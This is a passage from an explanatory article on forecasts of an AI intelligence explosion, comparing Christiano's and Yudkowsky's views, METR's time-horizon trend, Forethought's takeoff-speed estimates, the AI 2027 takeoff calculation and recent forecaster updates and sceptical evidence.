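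Christiano replied to the evolutionary argument by saying that evolution had never selected for the ability to do science. Chimpanzees gained little from being slightly better at it, so the ability could appear suddenly as a by-product of other changes. AI companies, however, measure how useful their models are and make money from small improvements, so they are unlikely to leave a large, easy improvement unused for long.

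The record so far supports Christiano's view of the capability curve. METR's time horizon has grown from seconds to days over many models, most of them modestly better than the last, and no model has gone from useless to superhuman at research in one step. Finding a missing ingredient could still produce a jump later. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), most ways of fully automating AI research before 2028 involve a large breakthrough that breaks the trend. It describes 80% reliability on month-long tasks as unlikely by the start of 2028, and argues that full automation probably wouldn't follow quickly even if AI reached that level.

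Christiano's economic prediction could fail even if AI capability grew smoothly. If AI surpassed people at almost everything in late 2027 and then doubled world output within a year, output would not have had time to double over four years first. Economic effects could lag behind capability because AI companies use their best systems internally before selling them, and other businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology. Yudkowsky expected regulation and inertia to cause such a delay.

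Such delays could also make AI's effects more gradual than its progress. GovAI notes that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, new supply chains and regulatory approval take time. Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risks, predicts in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) that "enormous inertia" in the real world will hold back complete social change.

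These delays slow some effects more than others. GovAI gives the example of AI that helps design both viruses and vaccines. A virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. In cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both mostly software, defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

### How long the explosion would take

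The most detailed estimate of an explosion's speed is *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought. It starts at the moment when AI can do all AI research and asks how far better software alone could then take it. The answer depends on three uncertain quantities:

- how much faster software improves immediately after the handover, with a central guess of 8 times and a range of 2 to 32
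- the returns to research, r, with a central value of 1.2
- how much software can improve before it reaches its limits

Davidson and Houlden drew many combinations of these values at random. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means what AI has recently gained in a year from both more computation and better software, so better software alone would have to produce gains as large as the two combined.

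If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, three years of progress amount to 11.7 doublings of effective compute. The table shows how the first two quantities affect the time software improvements alone would take to produce all 11.7 doublings. This simplified calculation uses the standard growth model, with no ceiling and no delay for retraining.

| Initial speed-up | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
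|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 11 years | 26 months | 13 months |
| 8 times | 33 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 32 times | 8 months | 7 weeks | 3 weeks |

The initial speed-up at the handover matters as much as r for the first few years' worth of progress, though most of the debate about an intelligence explosion concerns r. If the speed-up is big enough, three years' worth of progress happens in less than one year, even when r is below 1 and progress is already slowing. If the speed-up is small, the same progress takes more than a year even when r is 2.

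The ceiling matters more for ten years of progress than for three. In the central case, the formula gives three years of progress after about six months and ten years of progress after less than nine months. But ten years of progress would require software to become more than 500 billion times as efficient, so limits on software are an important reason for the drop from 60 to 20 per cent.

These probabilities apply only if AI takes over all AI research, and they aren't estimates of when that will happen. The initial speed-up and the distance to the ceiling are largely guesses, since nobody has observed fully automated research or knows how efficient software can get. The simulation shows what follows from these guesses and how much they affect the results, but running it thousands of times doesn't make the guesses more reliable.

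The takeoff forecast in *AI 2027* instead estimates how long people would need for each step without help from AI, then divides by how much AI would speed them up. The first step is from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all of the research and not only the programming. A commenter on Interconnects, who defends the possibility of a fast explosion, says the forecast puts this step at perhaps five years of human work without AI.

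The forecast assumes that research goes about 5 times as fast at the start of this step and 25 times as fast at the end. If the speed rises by the same percentage with each bit of progress, five years of work take

5 · (1/5 − 1/25)/ln 5 ≈ 0.5 years

By the forecast's estimate, people would need more than a century to complete the steps after that, up to an AI far better than people at everything. But the assumed speed-up also rises to hundreds of times, so in the scenario superhuman coders arrive in March 2027 and superintelligence follows around the end of that year.

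How sudden the change would be depends mostly on the multipliers, which have the least evidence behind them. If a shortage of chips for experiments held the speed-up to 10 times, a century of human work would still take ten years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's original forecasts had. An important reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation.

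Even without an intelligence explosion, AI labour could grow very quickly after full automation. GovAI points out that efficiency gains at the current pace would multiply an automated research workforce by 100 within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The hundredfold increase would take a little over four years if efficiency tripled every year, and two years if it grew tenfold every year.

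### What forecasters expect now

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates by years in both directions. In January 2026, HotNews.ro reported that the project's new forecast put superintelligence in 2034. By April, the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

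Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

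One estimate based on METR's findings was that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In an earlier comparison, discussed on Second Thoughts, the productivity gain from AI was only 17 per cent of what the scenario predicted. Such a large reversal suggests that research had sped up, that one of the estimates was wrong, or both.

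The November forecast rests on both the trend and the feedback. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several measures without assuming further acceleration. By this method, AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing what to work on, would reach the level of a superhuman researcher between July and September 2027. Employees' estimates of how much AI helped them pointed to mid-2028, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated pointed to late 2027. Some of these trends already include feedback, because AI had helped produce the recent pace they extend.

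Their full model includes the feedback explicitly. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and in the median one a superhuman AI researcher arrived in February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted progress was slower, because the acceleration in the remaining futures had been more gradual.

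Filtering the model this way assumes that METR's estimate is correct. But METR would not have been surprised if the overall acceleration had been only 1.3, and a lower true value would restore many of the slower futures that the filter removed. The model gave METR's estimate such a low probability that both the model and the estimate are suspect. The forecasters looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusions, and they called the analysis highly preliminary.

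In his November lectures, Christiano said there was no evidence that progress would slow within four years, BetaKit reports. If the next four years were like the period since 2018, he argued, the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything. This argument relies only on the trend. His shorter timeline also depends on AI speeding up AI research, and he asked what would happen if machine learning had a month like the one mathematics had in October.

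He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computation, though companies are also investing far more in automating it. This difference seriously weakens the comparison, because a mathematician can check a proof without training a model, while many ideas in machine learning have to wait for an experiment. The surge in mathematics shows that AI can transform a research field quickly when checking results takes little time and computation, but it is weaker evidence about fields where checking takes much more.

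Christiano's estimates reflect this uncertainty. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that over two months he raised his probability of a sustained acceleration from 50 per cent to about two thirds, based on data he had little confidence in. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" to superintelligence within one year if development doesn't slow down.

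Christiano's forecast of a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year is bold for someone who made the best-known case for a slow takeoff. It is consistent with that case, which was about the order of events and set no dates. Christiano says his most obvious mistake has been underestimating the speed of progress. In the lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he also says that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events can give the probability of an AI takeover. The same limit applies to his forecast for superintelligence.

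Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks METR only confirmed what AI companies had been saying about their own progress, and that people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier.

These forecasters rely on some of the same evidence, so they don't independently confirm one another. The AI Futures Project names METR's report as its biggest single source, and Christiano cites the same report as a main reason for changing his mind. If the redacted evidence turned out to be weak, several of the shortest forecasts would lengthen together.

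GovAI's paper, published in September, did not have that evidence. It tentatively extrapolates the trend to suggest that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Whether an explosion follows depends on the feedback, for which the paper relies on past estimates of r. At those values, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks once research had become ten times as fast. The paper gives no probability for this and calls for better data from inside the companies.

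Other forecasts give much longer timelines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 about when machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Because it combines many opinions, this forecast doesn't rest on one argument. But at four months per doubling, METR's horizon would double about 60 times before 2047, so anyone who still expects that date must think either that the trend will break or that task length is a poor guide to other kinds of work. The survey was done before METR published the trend, and about three years before METR's findings about Anthropic.

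Sceptics of a runaway explosion, whose case the magazine Mother Jones summarises, argue that recent gains depended on huge increases in money and computing power that may not continue. They also argue that these gains are easier to see on simulated tests than in real-world data, and that AI might become very good at AI research without becoming overwhelmingly powerful. They can still expect AI to overtake people in many fields and change the economy, but less suddenly.

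The sceptics also gained new evidence in November. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving, on a measure similar to the one behind METR's twofold speed-up at Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers still considered AI very useful, and many employees used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. Mother Jones describes OpenAI's published data as richer than the data in METR's report.

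The two findings are hard to reconcile if access to strong AI is enough to double the pace of research, because both companies have that access. Anthropic may use AI more effectively, or may have gained from something else that METR underrated. OpenAI's result also fits the nearly constant slope of the public capability index better than Anthropic's does. It weakens a forecast based on Anthropic alone, but doesn't rule out a later explosion, since feedback could strengthen as AI takes over more of the research.
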